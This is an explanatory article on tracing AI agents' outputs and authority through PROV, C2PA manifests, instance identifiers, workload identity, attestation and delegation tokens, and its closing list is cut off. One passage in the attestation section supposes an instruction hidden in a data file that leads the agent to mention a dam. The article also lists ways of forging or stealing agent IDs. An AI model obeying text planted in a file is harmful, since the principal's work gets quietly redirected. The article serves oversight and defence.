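# Tracing the ideas and data that AI agents produce, and the authority they act under

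## What is provenance, and what do records of AI outputs leave out?

Provenance is a record of what went into a thing, what process produced it, and who or what was responsible. Art dealers use the word for the chain of owners behind a painting. In computing it covers files and datasets, and it can cover ideas too. People use provenance to decide whether to trust information, how to combine it with other information, and whom to credit when they reuse it.

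AI agents make this history harder to keep. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, calls other software and sometimes starts further agents for parts of the task. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes companies in finance, healthcare and IT that already run such agents across organizational boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. A finding may pass through several programs before it reaches a reader, including some that no person started. The records in common use are mostly attached to the finished file and name the tool that made it.

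In an invented example, Maria, a researcher who studies rivers, asks an agent called Planner to clean a set of river-gauge readings by removing duplicates, filling short gaps and flagging values from broken sensors. Planner starts a second agent, Analyst, and gives it the job. Analyst returns a cleaned table. It also returns a hypothesis, which neither Maria nor Planner asked for, that the water level dips once a week because of how an upstream dam releases water. Planner includes both in a report, which Maria publishes. Some months later, an agent at another laboratory reuses the table and the hypothesis in its own work.

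Maria is the principal, the person on whose behalf the agents act. Analyst is a sub-agent, an agent that another agent started or gave work to. Planner and Analyst are each an agent instance, which means one running agent rather than the model or product behind it. Thousands of copies of the same model or product may be running at once.

### The PROV model

In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a general vocabulary for provenance. Its data model, *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), has three basic types: entity, activity and agent.

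In PROV-DM, an entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a web document, a file, a car or an idea. The analyst's hypothesis can therefore be recorded in PROV as an entity separate from the table. When a fixed aspect changes, the result is a new entity, so a news site's front page on Tuesday and its front page on Wednesday are two entities. If somebody refines the hypothesis a week later, the refined version is also a new entity. An activity is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as editing a file or running a statistical analysis. An agent is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for what another agent does.

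PROV uses "agent" more broadly than the AI field does. It includes people and organizations, so Maria and her university are both agents in PROV. Programs fall under a subtype called the software agent, which PROV-DM defines as running software. This definition fits an agent instance fairly well but fits a product badly, because a product version, such as version 2.0, is not itself a running program.

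Relations connect the three types. These five do most of the work; the examples are Moreau and Missier's.

| Relation | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `used` | an activity to an entity that it took in | baking, to the eggs |
| `wasGeneratedBy` | an entity to the activity that produced it | a file, to the program run that created it |
| `wasDerivedFrom` | an entity to an earlier entity that influenced it | a painting, to the canvas |
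| `wasAttributedTo` | an entity to an agent responsible for it | a blog post, to its author |
| `actedOnBehalfOf` | an agent to the agent it represents | a student who puts up a web page, to the department |

Another relation, `wasAssociatedWith`, links an activity to the agents that had a part in it. It can also include a plan, which is the steps the agent intended to follow.

One thing is derived from another only if an activity used the second to generate the first and the second influenced the result. Moreau and Missier give the example of an artist who mixes a paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture would not normally count as derived from that paint. PROV-DM provides no test for influence and leaves it to "unspecified means". For AI agents, this means that software can automatically log that Analyst opened a file,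 but somebody has to judge whether the file shaped the hypothesis and add that to the record.

Delegation ordinarily means that one party grants some of its authority to another. PROV-DM defines it more loosely, so an agent can also assign the authority to itself, as when somebody helps out unasked. An `actedOnBehalfOf` arrow from Planner to Maria therefore records that Planner acted for her, but not whether she permitted it, and the arrow's standard parts have no place for any limits she set. The arrow also doesn't show how responsibility is divided. Moreau and Missier describe a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All four are responsible "in some way", but the model doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears.

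In the PROV graph of Maria's case, every arrow points from a thing to what it depended on. The newest item is the other laboratory's result, which `wasDerivedFrom` the cleaned table and the hypothesis and `wasGeneratedBy` a run that `used` both. The table and the hypothesis each `wasGeneratedBy` Analyst's run, which `used` the raw gauge readings. The table `wasDerivedFrom` the readings, and the hypothesis `wasDerivedFrom` the table. The table and the hypothesis each `wasAttributedTo` Analyst. Analyst `actedOnBehalfOf` Planner, and Planner `actedOnBehalfOf` Maria. The published report `wasDerivedFrom` the table and the hypothesis and `wasGeneratedBy` Planner's run.

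The other laboratory's agent has an `actedOnBehalfOf` arrow to somebody at that laboratory and none to Maria, although its result depends on her material. The material and the authority both trace back to Maria up to the report, but only the material does after that, so a record of one cannot replace a record of the other.

The complete graph has two gaps. First, none of PROV's relations marks an output as unrequested. A reader could work that out only if the record included Maria's request as a plan, by noticing that she asked for cleaning and not for explanations. Second, the arrow from the hypothesis to the table is correct but doesn't show where Analyst got the idea of a dam. The gauge readings are only numbers and times, so the idea must have come from somewhere else, perhaps a map Analyst looked up, a note in the file's header, or text in the underlying model's training data.

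Whoever records the graph may also be mistaken or dishonest. PROV partly addresses this with the bundle, a named set of provenance statements that counts as an entity and so can have its own provenance. If Analyst recorded its own work, the bundle can be attributed to Analyst, and readers can take that into account. But PROV is a vocabulary, which researchers have since extended to AI agents, and it can't prevent false statements. Records need cryptography to protect them against forgery and later alteration.

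### Hashes, signatures and tokens

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a file. The common formula SHA-256 produces 256 bits whatever the file's size. Changing one digit in Maria's table produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A record that stores the hash therefore identifies exactly which table it describes. Hashes work much better for data than for ideas, because rewording the dam hypothesis changes its hash even when the meaning stays the same.

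A digital signature depends on a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and uses it to compute the signature from the document's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the document. A certificate, signed by an authority the reader trusts, identifies the public key's owner. A valid signature proves only that a holder of the private key signed those exact bytes, not that the document is true.

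A token is a signed, usually short-lived digital statement that its holder presents to show what it may do. A token for Planner might state that the holder may read the river-gauge folder until six in the evening. The storage server checks the signature and the time and opens the folder. The set of actions that a delegation permits is its scope, in this case reading one folder. (OAuth access tokens and JSON Web Tokens are the usual formats.)

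Tokens combine two functions that are easy to confuse: authentication, which establishes who is making a request, and authorization, which establishes what they may do. A server can verify that a request comes from Analyst and still have no grounds for letting Analyst publish anything. It may also accept a valid permission from an unknown party, because anyone who holds a copy of the simplest kind of token can use it. Otsuka and colleagues assessed existing standards on the two functions separately and found authentication more mature. They judged that authorization works for simple grants, but that no deployed standard verifies a chain of several grants.

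Practice lags behind even the mature part. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect passwords for programs. If Planner, Analyst and forty other agents all log in with one key, the server's records can establish only that something with the key read the folder.

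### What a label on a finished file records

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for labels on media files. Each label is a manifest, a signed history stored in the file or in a separate file beside it. *Content Credentials*, C2PA's technical specification, defines the parts of a manifest as assertions, which are statements about the file; a claim that gathers the assertions; and a signature over the claim. The coalition prefers established technology to new inventions (C2PA, 2025), so the signatures use X.509 certificates, the type that web browsers check.

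Suppose Planner is an instance of a product called ResearchAgent, which labels Maria's PDF report along the lines of C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026). The manifest would look roughly like this. The values in the last column are invented.

| Part of the manifest | What it holds | For Maria's report |
|---|---|---|
| hard binding | a hash that ties the manifest to one file | the hash of the PDF |
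| `action` | how the file came about: `c2pa.created` for something new, `c2pa.opened` for work on an existing file | `c2pa.created` |
| `when` | the time of the action | 15 March 2026, 14:30 |
| `softwareAgent` | name and version of the tool | ResearchAgent, 2.0 |
| `digitalSourceType` | a term from a fixed list for the kind of origin | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`, wholly the output of a trained model |
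| `c2pa.ai-disclosure` (optional) | type of model; if available also its name, the scientific field and the level of human oversight | a language model; hydrology; `prompt_guided` |
| `inputTo` ingredients (optional) | prompts, reference files, settings such as the random seed | Maria's request; the readings |
| claim signature | the seal over all of this | the signature of ResearchAgent's vendor |

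The standard can record more than this one manifest shows, including a file's successive versions and changes to single paragraphs. If Maria corrects two sentences by hand, her editor can add a manifest that records the earlier version as the file's parent and marks the new changes as `humanEdits`. A `changes` field can mark which parts of a file an action affected. C2PA gives the example of a PDF in which an AI system wrote paragraphs 3 to 5 of the first section.

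The manifest records much less about the work behind the file. `softwareAgent` holds a name and a version, and none of the worked examples in C2PA's paper identifies a running instance. The guidance allows a developer to put an instance identifier in a custom field, but the other laboratory's software probably couldn't interpret it. The `inputTo` ingredients come closest to a record of sources. They are optional, and C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data, which gives developers a reason to omit them. C2PA also treats them as context, separate from the material that a file incorporates. They list what went into the model but don't show which input led to which sentence. If the gauge readings have no manifest of their own, a checking program notes that their provenance is unknown and continues.

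Creator Assertions' *Identity Assertion* (2024), a specification for an addition to the manifest, explains that the basic signature comes from the vendor whose software or hardware produced the claim. With the addition, Maria can prove that she controls a digital identity and state her role in making the file. This usefully adds a person to the record, but it does not show that she allowed Planner to start Analyst, or what Analyst was permitted to do.

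The C2PA manifest still does what the coalition wants, which is to let people tell whether a machine made or altered a picture or video. European law now has the same aim. Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires a machine-readable mark on synthetic text, images, video and audio so that others can detect them as AI-made, according to *AI Act update* from FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Generative systems already on the market by then have until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt and EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. Content already in circulation before August needs no mark, though the European Commission recommends one where technically feasible. Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describe the Commission's voluntary code of practice on how to do the marking. None of these accounts mentions a duty to name the agent instance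 or the person it acted for.

### What the label on Maria's report would miss

A report with a valid manifest and a lawful mark would still leave four things out.

1. Which instance contributed. The label would name ResearchAgent 2.0. Analyst would not appear, and if Analyst is a copy of the same product, a second entry for it would read exactly like Planner's. This matters as soon as something goes wrong. If Analyst's run had a faulty unit conversion, the other laboratory needs to know whether its table came from that run, and the label fits every run of version 2.0 equally well.

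2. Under whose authority it acted. Maria asked Planner for a cleaning job, and Planner decided to bring in Analyst. No standard field in the manifest above holds either step. Other common formats have the same gap. Christopher Allen, in *Who Stands Behind the Work?*, tried to describe an essay that he directed, the AI model Claude drafted and his editor revised. Schema.org, a widespread vocabulary for web pages, let him list the contributors but not say who acted for whom. CRediT, the scheme that academic publishers use, has fourteen roles, all of equal rank. Allen found PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` the closest match, with the reservation that PROV's designers had data processing in mind and gave it no terms for commissioning or curating a work.

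3. From what material each finding came. At best the label lists the readings and the request as inputs to the whole report. The table does come from the readings. The hypothesis needs a dam as well, and whatever supplied the dam may be missing from the list, particularly if Analyst looked it up halfway through its run or the model had it from training.

4. Who first had the hypothesis. The `when` field dates the making of the PDF, which is later than Analyst's run. When the other laboratory publishes, its file gets a manifest with its own date and its own tool, and a reader who sees only that file will credit the idea to the wrong agent. PROV can do better, because it can treat the hypothesis as an entity and record the moment at which Analyst's run generated it. Even that time shows only when the idea turned up in this run. A hydrologist may have published it twenty years earlier, and the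 model may have read the paper.

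## What counts as one agent instance?

An agent instance is one running agent, but "the agent" can mean at least six things. Someone who says that Analyst made a mistake may be blaming the trained model, the product built on it, the university's configuration of that product, one process on one server, one conversation, or whichever program was filling the analyst role that day. Each can have its own identifier, and which identifier is useful depends on the question.

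| What "the agent" may mean | In Analyst's case | Question that its identifier answers |
|---|---|---|
| model weights, the numbers that training produced | the language model behind Analyst | Which results came from a faulty model? |
| product | ResearchAgent 2.0 | Which version of the software has the bug? |
| deployment, the product as one organization has configured it | the university's standing instructions and list of permitted tools | Which configuration let the agent open this folder? |
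| running process | one program in execution on one server | What does an administrator have to stop? |
| conversation with its memory | the requests, files and replies so far, plus saved notes | What could this finding have drawn on? |
| role in a task | the analyst in Maria's cleaning job | Which part of the job went wrong? |

If the model's developer discovers that the model confuses feet with metres, the other laboratory needs to know which model cleaned its table. A process identifier would not help, because the process ended months ago. An administrator who sees Analyst flooding a data server with requests does need the process identifier, because withdrawing the whole model would also stop everyone else's work.

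Otsuka and colleagues make similar distinctions, using "agent" for the configured deployment and "workload" for the running process. They also point out that a model card, in which developers describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, gives no cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one described.

### Identifiers for single instances

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving identifiers to instances as well as describing whole systems. They compared this with aviation, where all Boeing 747s share a design but each aircraft has a tail number linked to its own maintenance and incident history. AI systems had design documentation but no equivalent identifier for each instance. API tokens usually identify a user or a device, and user accounts identify users, so neither distinguishes two sessions that Maria has open at the same time.

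Chan and colleagues define an instance by a context window and an initial user. The context window is the text available to the model when it produces its next output. For a chatbot, an instance is roughly one chat session, but regenerating a reply creates a new instance.

In their scheme, an ID contains an identifier, which is a unique string, and attributes, which are any useful facts about the instance. Attributes can include its past incidents, test results, system prompt (the standing instructions it works under) and relations to other instances. Analyst's ID could therefore name Planner as its ancestor. Chan and colleagues give the example of an influence campaign in which one instance creates many descendants and each tries to influence one person. If the descendants' IDs record their ancestry, an investigator who catches one can find the instance that started the campaign. *Infrastructure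 for AI Agents* (2025) compares instance IDs to process IDs, the numbers an operating system uses to monitor or restrict one program without affecting the others.

An ID is useful only if the party that receives it can trust it. Chan and colleagues list three attacks: altering an ID in transit, forging an ID in somebody else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the attacker's own instance. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. The third attack is harder to stop because the stolen ID is real and its signature is valid, so a defence has to tie the ID to the running instance.

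Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact real people. They wanted instances without IDs to keep their access to services.

### Workload identity

Large computing operations already tie identifiers to running processes. Engineers call this workload identity, and a common standard for it is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone).

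1. Analyst's process starts and asks a small program on the same machine for an identity.
2. The small program checks facts about the process with the operating system or cloud platform, such as which software package it came from and which account it runs under.
3. If the facts match an entry that an administrator registered beforehand, an issuing server signs a certificate containing a name and a public key. The process holds the matching private key.
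4. Analyst proves its identity to other services by signing with the private key. The certificate soon expires, often within an hour, and the process has to obtain a new one.

Someone who copies the certificate but not the private key cannot use it. A technique called DPoP protects access tokens in a similar way. The holder signs each request with a private key, so a stolen token is of little use on its own. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed to DPoP in an August 2026 post. NIST also advised giving short-lived agents equally short-lived credentials. It warned against lending an agent a person's login, because that makes it hard to tell who performed an action.

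Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE, a related effort at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), as ready for production use, but stress that workload identity authenticates the container and not what happens inside it. Step 3 also has a limitation, because SPIFFE allows many copies of one service to share a name, and operators often use it that way. Two copies of Analyst would then have different keys but the same name, and a log that stored only the name would be no more precise than the label on Maria's report.

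### Standards bodies and governments

The IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed this difference between software and instance in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the WIMSE and OAuth working groups. OAuth is a standard for granting programs access, and its servers recognize a program by its client identifier. Flanagan writes that the community has not always been precise about whether an identity belongs to a piece of software or to one running instance of it. She asks what the service at the other end needs to know when an agent starts a sub-agent.

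She answers that it depends on the purpose. Somebody working out liability for a bad purchase needs to know which entities took part. A service that just decides whether to allow a request may need only proof of permission. This is a fair objection to putting every identifier into every request, especially since identifiers can expose the people behind the agents. It is a weaker objection to recording the identifiers, because nobody knows at the time of a request whether an investigation will follow.

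In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked how an enterprise might identify the agents it deploys. It also asked whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a particular task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The NIST paper drew more than 600 responses.

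*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October with ten tenets, which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are higher. Its permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to attempt, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident log that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet every tenet, and it plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

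The tenets rule out forty agents sharing one login. The phrase "whoever launched it" also fits a single run better than a product. But the summary gives no rule for counting agents, so an organization could read "every agent" as every deployment and still fail to track separate runs.

Government rules mostly cover things other than agent instances. Otsuka and colleagues compared five jurisdictions in April 2026 and listed no register of agent instances in any of them. The European Union requires member states to offer digital identity wallets, but these are for citizens. China has labelling rules for AI-generated content and draft rules on virtual humans that would forbid bypassing authentication. Singapore's cybersecurity agency lists identity spoofing among the threats to agents and recommends authentication controls. The United States has no federal law on AI identity. In August, the intelligence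 official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified system across agencies for establishing an agent's identity (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

### Four rules and five hard cases

None of this determines when an agent needs a new identifier. The obvious rules are that work belongs to one instance as long as the process, key, memory or task stays the same.

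Whether a rule gives the right answer depends on what the count is for. For tracing a finding, the count should depend on what material the work could have drawn on. Two stretches of work belong to one instance if the later one carried on with what the earlier one had in view, and to two instances if each had material that the other lacked. On that basis, these are the right answers in five hard cases.

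- **Copied session.** Planner copies Analyst's session halfway through, and both copies carry on with different files. There are two instances from that moment, with a common past.
- **Upgraded model.** The vendor replaces the model while Analyst is filling gaps in the readings. There is one instance, but the record has to show when the model changed.
- **Resumed session.** Planner pauses Analyst and resumes it later on another server. There is one instance.
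- **Shared memory.** Analyst and another sub-agent, Mapper, write to the same notes file. There are two instances.
- **Short-lived sub-agent.** Analyst starts a helper that looks up a sensor's units and ends after four seconds. The helper is an instance of its own, because a wrong unit from it could spoil the whole table.

| Rule | Copied session | Upgraded model | Resumed session | Shared memory | Short-lived sub-agent |
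|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same process | wrong if both copies stay in one process | misses the change | wrong | right if each has its own process | wrong if it runs inside Analyst's process |
| same key | wrong if the key is in the copy | misses the change | wrong if the new server issues a new key | right if each has its own key | wrong if it borrows Analyst's key |
| same memory | wrong at the moment of copying | misses the change | right | wrong | wrong if it saves nothing |
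| same task | wrong | misses the change | right | wrong if both work on one job | wrong if the lookup is part of the cleaning |

The process rule fails on the resumed session because the new server has to start a new process. It misses the upgrade because Analyst's process often uses a model on the vendor's computers and keeps running when the vendor swaps that model. Operating systems also reuse process numbers, so a bare number in an old log may refer to two unrelated programs.

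If each private key counts as one instance, the count depends on how people manage keys. If an operator copies a session's whole folder, including the private key, both copies sign with the same key and count as one instance. Otsuka and colleagues argue that enforcing an instance's uniqueness requires binding it to hardware, for example by keeping the key in a chip that will not release it. But such a key cannot follow a paused session to another server, so the resumed session would need a new key and count as a new instance. The rule also splits a day's work into 24 instances if every hourly certificate comes with a new key.

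Memory comes closest to what users usually mean by "the same agent". *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) holds that an agent's identity, memory and executable code must continue, while the model and the harness (the software that feeds the model its inputs and carries out its tool calls) may change. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) also locates persistence in an agent's installed state rather than in the model's weights. Its benchmark gives an agent a private folder and holds 32 fresh conversations with it. Counting by memory gives one agent, while Chan and colleagues' definition gives 32 instances. Counting one agent makes sense for somebody who wants an assistant to remember her next week, but it doesn't help anybody find the conversation in which a mistake arose.

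The memory rule can't determine which process is the original agent when two receive the same memory, because both have an equal claim. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* includes who may authorize a successor in the agent's specification. This seems right, because nothing in the two copies can settle which one continues the old agent, so someone has to decide and the record has to include the decision.

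The task rule does worst. It handles the resumed session correctly, but it counts the two copies as one instance, and does the same with Analyst and Mapper whenever they work on the same job. Whether it counts the helper separately depends on how finely someone divided the work into tasks.

Chan and colleagues' rule, that one instance has the same context window and the same initial user throughout, gives the right count in all five cases, though it too fails to show the model upgrade. The rule is weakest on long runs, because many harnesses replace older text with a summary when the context window fills up, and it is unclear whether the agent still has the same context window afterwards. Chan and colleagues say their simple definition leaves out memory, and they offer a more general one separately.

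*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) assigns a new identifier to each copy of an agent and to each run of a short-lived agent. A long-lived agent keeps its identifier through restarts as long as its core attributes and memory persist. These rules handle three of the cases well, but whether an agent keeps its identifier after a model upgrade depends on whether the model counts as a core attribute.

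*How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, takes a different approach. It counts agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, and discusses whether seventeen cooperating instances of Claude are one agent or seventeen. A court may have good reasons to treat them as one, but a provenance record should still list all seventeen, because only one of them may have misread the units. An investigator can group the entries into one agent later, but can't split a single entry into seventeen if nobody recorded the details.

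### A record for Analyst

A single identifier is not enough. If it stays the same through the upgrade, it can't be used to tell which results came from the old model. If it changes with the model, the process or the key, it breaks up a continuous piece of work. Combining everything into one long string also breaks up the work, because the string changes whenever any part of it does. The record needs one stable identifier for the instance, linked to the identifiers for the model, process and key, with the times when each applied. Chan and colleagues suggested something similar, that future identifiers might refer to an instance between two moments.

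Suppose that Analyst's run included a model upgrade and a move to another server. With invented values, its record could look like this.

```
instance      example.edu/agents/analyst-7f3a
started by    example.edu/agents/planner-19c2
role          clean the river-gauge readings
product       ResearchAgent 2.0
deployment    hash 5b1e... of system prompt and tool list
memory        notes file N-3, shared with mapper-c40d

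part 1        15 March 2026, 13:02 to 13:20
  model       model-4.1
  process     server 12, no. 4127, started 13:02:07
  key         certificate A-881

part 2        13:20 to 13:31
  model       model-4.2 (upgrade by vendor)
  process     as in part 1
  key         as in part 1
  output      cleaned table, hash 9e07...

part 3        13:50 to 14:12
  continues   part 2, by decision of planner-19c2
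  model       model-4.2
  process     server 30, no. 902, started 13:50:03
  key         certificate B-017
  output      dam hypothesis, hash 31ac...
```

In PROV terms, the instance is a software agent, each part is an activity, and the model is an entity that the activity used. If model-4.1 turns out to confuse feet with metres, a search for that model finds part 1. The table may be wrong even though Analyst finished it with model-4.2, because the later part built on part 1. To cut off the running process at 14:00, an administrator would revoke certificate B-017 and leave every other copy of ResearchAgent alone.

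If Planner had copied the session at 13:31, the copy would have its own instance identifier and a line naming part 2 of analyst-7f3a as its starting point. The four-second helper would have a short record with Analyst under "started by".

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one domain, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. "Server 12, no. 4127" is useful only to the university's administrators. The other laboratory needs the global identifier in the first line, and the university needs a way to match it to its local ones. The global identifier also has to outlast the certificates and must never be reused for another instance, since the laboratory may look it up months after Analyst stopped. Chan and colleagues note that a C2PA manifest can point to an ID, so the label on Maria's report could include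 it.

### What attestation adds

So far, the record contains only what somebody entered. The university, or a faulty program, could write "ResearchAgent 2.0" when a modified version was running. Attestation is signed evidence about what software was running, and in what configuration, when a record was made.

The check in step 2 of workload identity is a simple form of attestation. It relies on answers from the operating system, which whoever controls the machine can falsify. A stronger form uses a security chip. While the software loads, the machine computes a hash of each component and the chip stores the results. A verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the stored hashes and the number together, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The verifier compares the hashes with those of the published software. The random number shows that the answer is not a recording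 of an earlier one.

For Analyst, such evidence could show that server 30 had loaded the genuine ResearchAgent 2.0, with the system prompt and tool list whose hash is 5b1e. If the chip also holds the key for certificate B-017, a copy of the session on another machine cannot sign with that key.

The evidence covers only the machine that produced it. If Analyst sends its text to a model on the vendor's computers, the university's chip can't show which weights produced the reply. The only evidence for "Model-4.2" is then the vendor's claim, unless the vendor supplies an attestation too.

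Attestation also doesn't explain behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same inputs, so proof of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. If somebody had hidden a sentence in the gauge file telling agents to mention a dam, Analyst might have obeyed it even with every component intact and every hash correct. The attestation would look the same whether Analyst had followed that sentence, noticed the weekly dip and guessed, or recalled a paper from its training data. Analyst's own explanation would not prove which of these happened, since even a signed explanation could be false.

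## How can an agent's authority be traced back to a person?

The record for analyst-7f3a includes the line "started by planner-19c2", which identifies the program that launched Analyst. The line doesn't show that Maria allowed Planner to bring in help, or what Analyst was permitted to do with her files. To show both, the record needs an authorization chain, the ordered series of delegations that links an agent's act to a principal.

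### Acting as Maria or acting for Maria

The quickest way to give Planner access to the gauge folder is to lend it Maria's login, the practice NIST warned against. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, 2020), an internet standard usually cited as RFC 8693, calls this kind of arrangement impersonation. It contrasts impersonation with delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and identifies itself to the service as somebody else's representative.

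When Analyst saves the cleaned table, the two arrangements would leave different log entries:

```
impersonation  13:31  maria@example.edu                   saved cleaned table
delegation     13:31  analyst-7f3a for maria@example.edu  saved cleaned table
```

An impersonating agent need not have all of a person's rights. Jones allows for limits on scope and time, and even permission that works only once. These limits reduce the damage a faulty agent can do. But they don't help anyone who reads the log afterwards, because the entry would look the same if Maria had saved the file herself.

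### The "speaks for" relation

The logic of delegation is older than AI agents. In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) studied requests that passed through a workstation, an operating system and an application before reaching a file server. They built their theory on the relation "A speaks for B", which means that whenever A says something, we can believe that B says the same thing. For example, a terminal speaks for the user who sits at it, and an encryption key speaks for its owner.

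If Planner spoke for Maria, its requests would count as hers, which is impersonation again. The theory therefore adds a compound party, "Planner for Maria", which an access list can treat differently from Maria alone. Lampson and colleagues derive Planner's right to act as this compound party in the few steps below, where M is Maria, P is Planner and `=>` means "speaks for". `P|M` is Planner quoting Maria, as in "Planner says that Maria says".

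```
(1)  M says (P|M => P for M)              Maria delegates
(2)  P|M says (P|M => P for M)            Planner accepts
(3)  (M and P|M) says (P|M => P for M)    from (1) and (2)
(4)  (M and P|M) => P for M               axiom
(5)  P|M => P for M                       from (3) and (4), handoff rule
```

By the axiom in (4), whatever Maria and Planner-quoting-Maria both say counts as said by "Planner for Maria". Under the handoff rule, if X speaks for Y, and X says that Z speaks for Y, then Z speaks for Y. After (5), Planner can send the server "Maria says: read the gauge folder", and the server can treat the message as a request from "Planner for Maria". Without (1), the same message would prove nothing, because Planner could be mistaken or lying about what Maria said.

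Both parties have to consent because a statement by "Planner for Maria" is supposed to come from both Planner and Maria. PROV's `actedOnBehalfOf` relation is weaker because someone can record it without asking either party.

The steps repeat for Analyst, with "P for M" in place of M, and produce "Analyst for (Planner for Maria)". Planner can make this second delegation without Maria, because (5) already lets it speak for "P for M". To prevent that, Maria needs a narrower relation. Lampson and colleagues mention one that holds only for certain statements, such as requests to read a file.

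### Token exchange for Maria, Planner and Analyst

RFC 8693 defines a way to record delegation in the tokens that web services already use. An authorization server, run here by Maria's university, takes in existing tokens and issues new ones.

1. Maria logs in and receives a token that identifies her.
2. Planner sends the server Maria's token as the `subject_token` and its own as the `actor_token`. The server issues a token with Maria as the subject and Planner as the actor.
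3. When Planner starts Analyst, it sends the server the token from step 2 as the `subject_token`, and a token that identifies Analyst as the `actor_token`. The server issues a new token for Analyst.

If Planner left out the `actor_token`, the new token could contain only Maria's identity, which would be impersonation. Even if Planner sends both tokens, whether the new one shows both parties depends on the server's policy.

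Analyst's token, with invented values, contains the following. The server's signature covers all of it.

```
{
  "iss":   "login.example.edu",
  "aud":   "gauges.example.edu",
  "sub":   "maria@example.edu",
  "scope": "gauges.read clean.write",
  "exp":   1773586800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "example.edu/agents/analyst-7f3a",
    "act": {
      "sub": "example.edu/agents/planner-19c2"
    }
  }
}
```

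`iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service it is meant for, and `sub` is the person on whose behalf the request is made. `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since 1970, here 15:00 on 15 March 2026. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, Analyst, and the `act` inside it identifies the previous actor, Planner. In a longer chain, the oldest actor would be nested deepest.

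When a service decides whether to grant a request, it must consider only the top-level claims and the current actor. Jones describes the earlier actors as "informational only". The gauge server would therefore violate the standard if it refused Analyst because Planner was involved. If the university distrusts Planner, its authorization server has to refuse the exchange in step 3.

The nested entries are still useful as history, but they contain identities without expiry times, so the token doesn't show when Planner's authority ended. The standard also requires the server to validate both incoming tokens but doesn't require it to check that they belong to the same job. A server that skips this check could combine a token from Maria's cleaning job with a token for an agent from an unrelated job, and sign a history of a delegation that never took place.

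The optional `may_act` claim reduces this risk by listing who may become the actor. Maria's token could list Planner, but listing Analyst is harder because analyst-7f3a had no identifier until Planner started it.

### Each hop can only narrow the authority

Planner shouldn't be able to give Analyst more than Maria gave Planner. If S1 and E1 are the scope and expiry time of one hop, and S2 and E2 those of the next, the rule is:

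```
S2 is a subset of S1     and     E2 is no later than E1
```

Engineers call this attenuation. The table shows Maria's grant to Planner and two grants that Planner might try to make.

| Hop | Scope | Expires | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria to Planner | read gauge folder, write to `clean` folder, start sub-agents | 18:00 | starting point |
| Planner to Analyst | read gauge folder, write to `clean` folder | 15:00 | valid |
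| Planner to Analyst | read gauge folder, publish on the university's website | 20:00 | invalid, because Planner may not publish and its own authority ends at 18:00 |

The valid grant leaves out the right to start sub-agents, so Analyst couldn't pass its authority on to a helper.

The only `scope` claim in Analyst's token holds Analyst's scope. Planner's scope isn't in the token, so the gauge server can't compare the two and has to trust that the authorization server did. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), a draft addressed to the IETF's WIMSE working group, identifies this as a gap in token exchange. It would require that any service be able to check the narrowing from the material it receives.

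Macaroons, which are tokens to which a holder can add restrictions, come closer. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), an agent like Planner could derive a narrower token for a sub-agent by adding a deadline, a task identifier or a limit on the number of uses. A restriction has an effect only if the receiving service can interpret it.

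Even a correctly checked subset of permissions can grant too much access. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify the task's purpose or which documents are relevant. Narrowing the permissions at each hop also doesn't limit what several agents can do together. If Maria allows Planner 1,000 downloads and Planner grants the same allowance to three sub-agents, every hop is valid, but the sub-agents can make 3,000 downloads in total. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, list limits on aggregation among the main unresolved gaps.

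If a service receives every grant in the chain, it can check Analyst's request as follows.

1. Verify that the first grant comes from Maria, using a key that the service has reason to connect with her.
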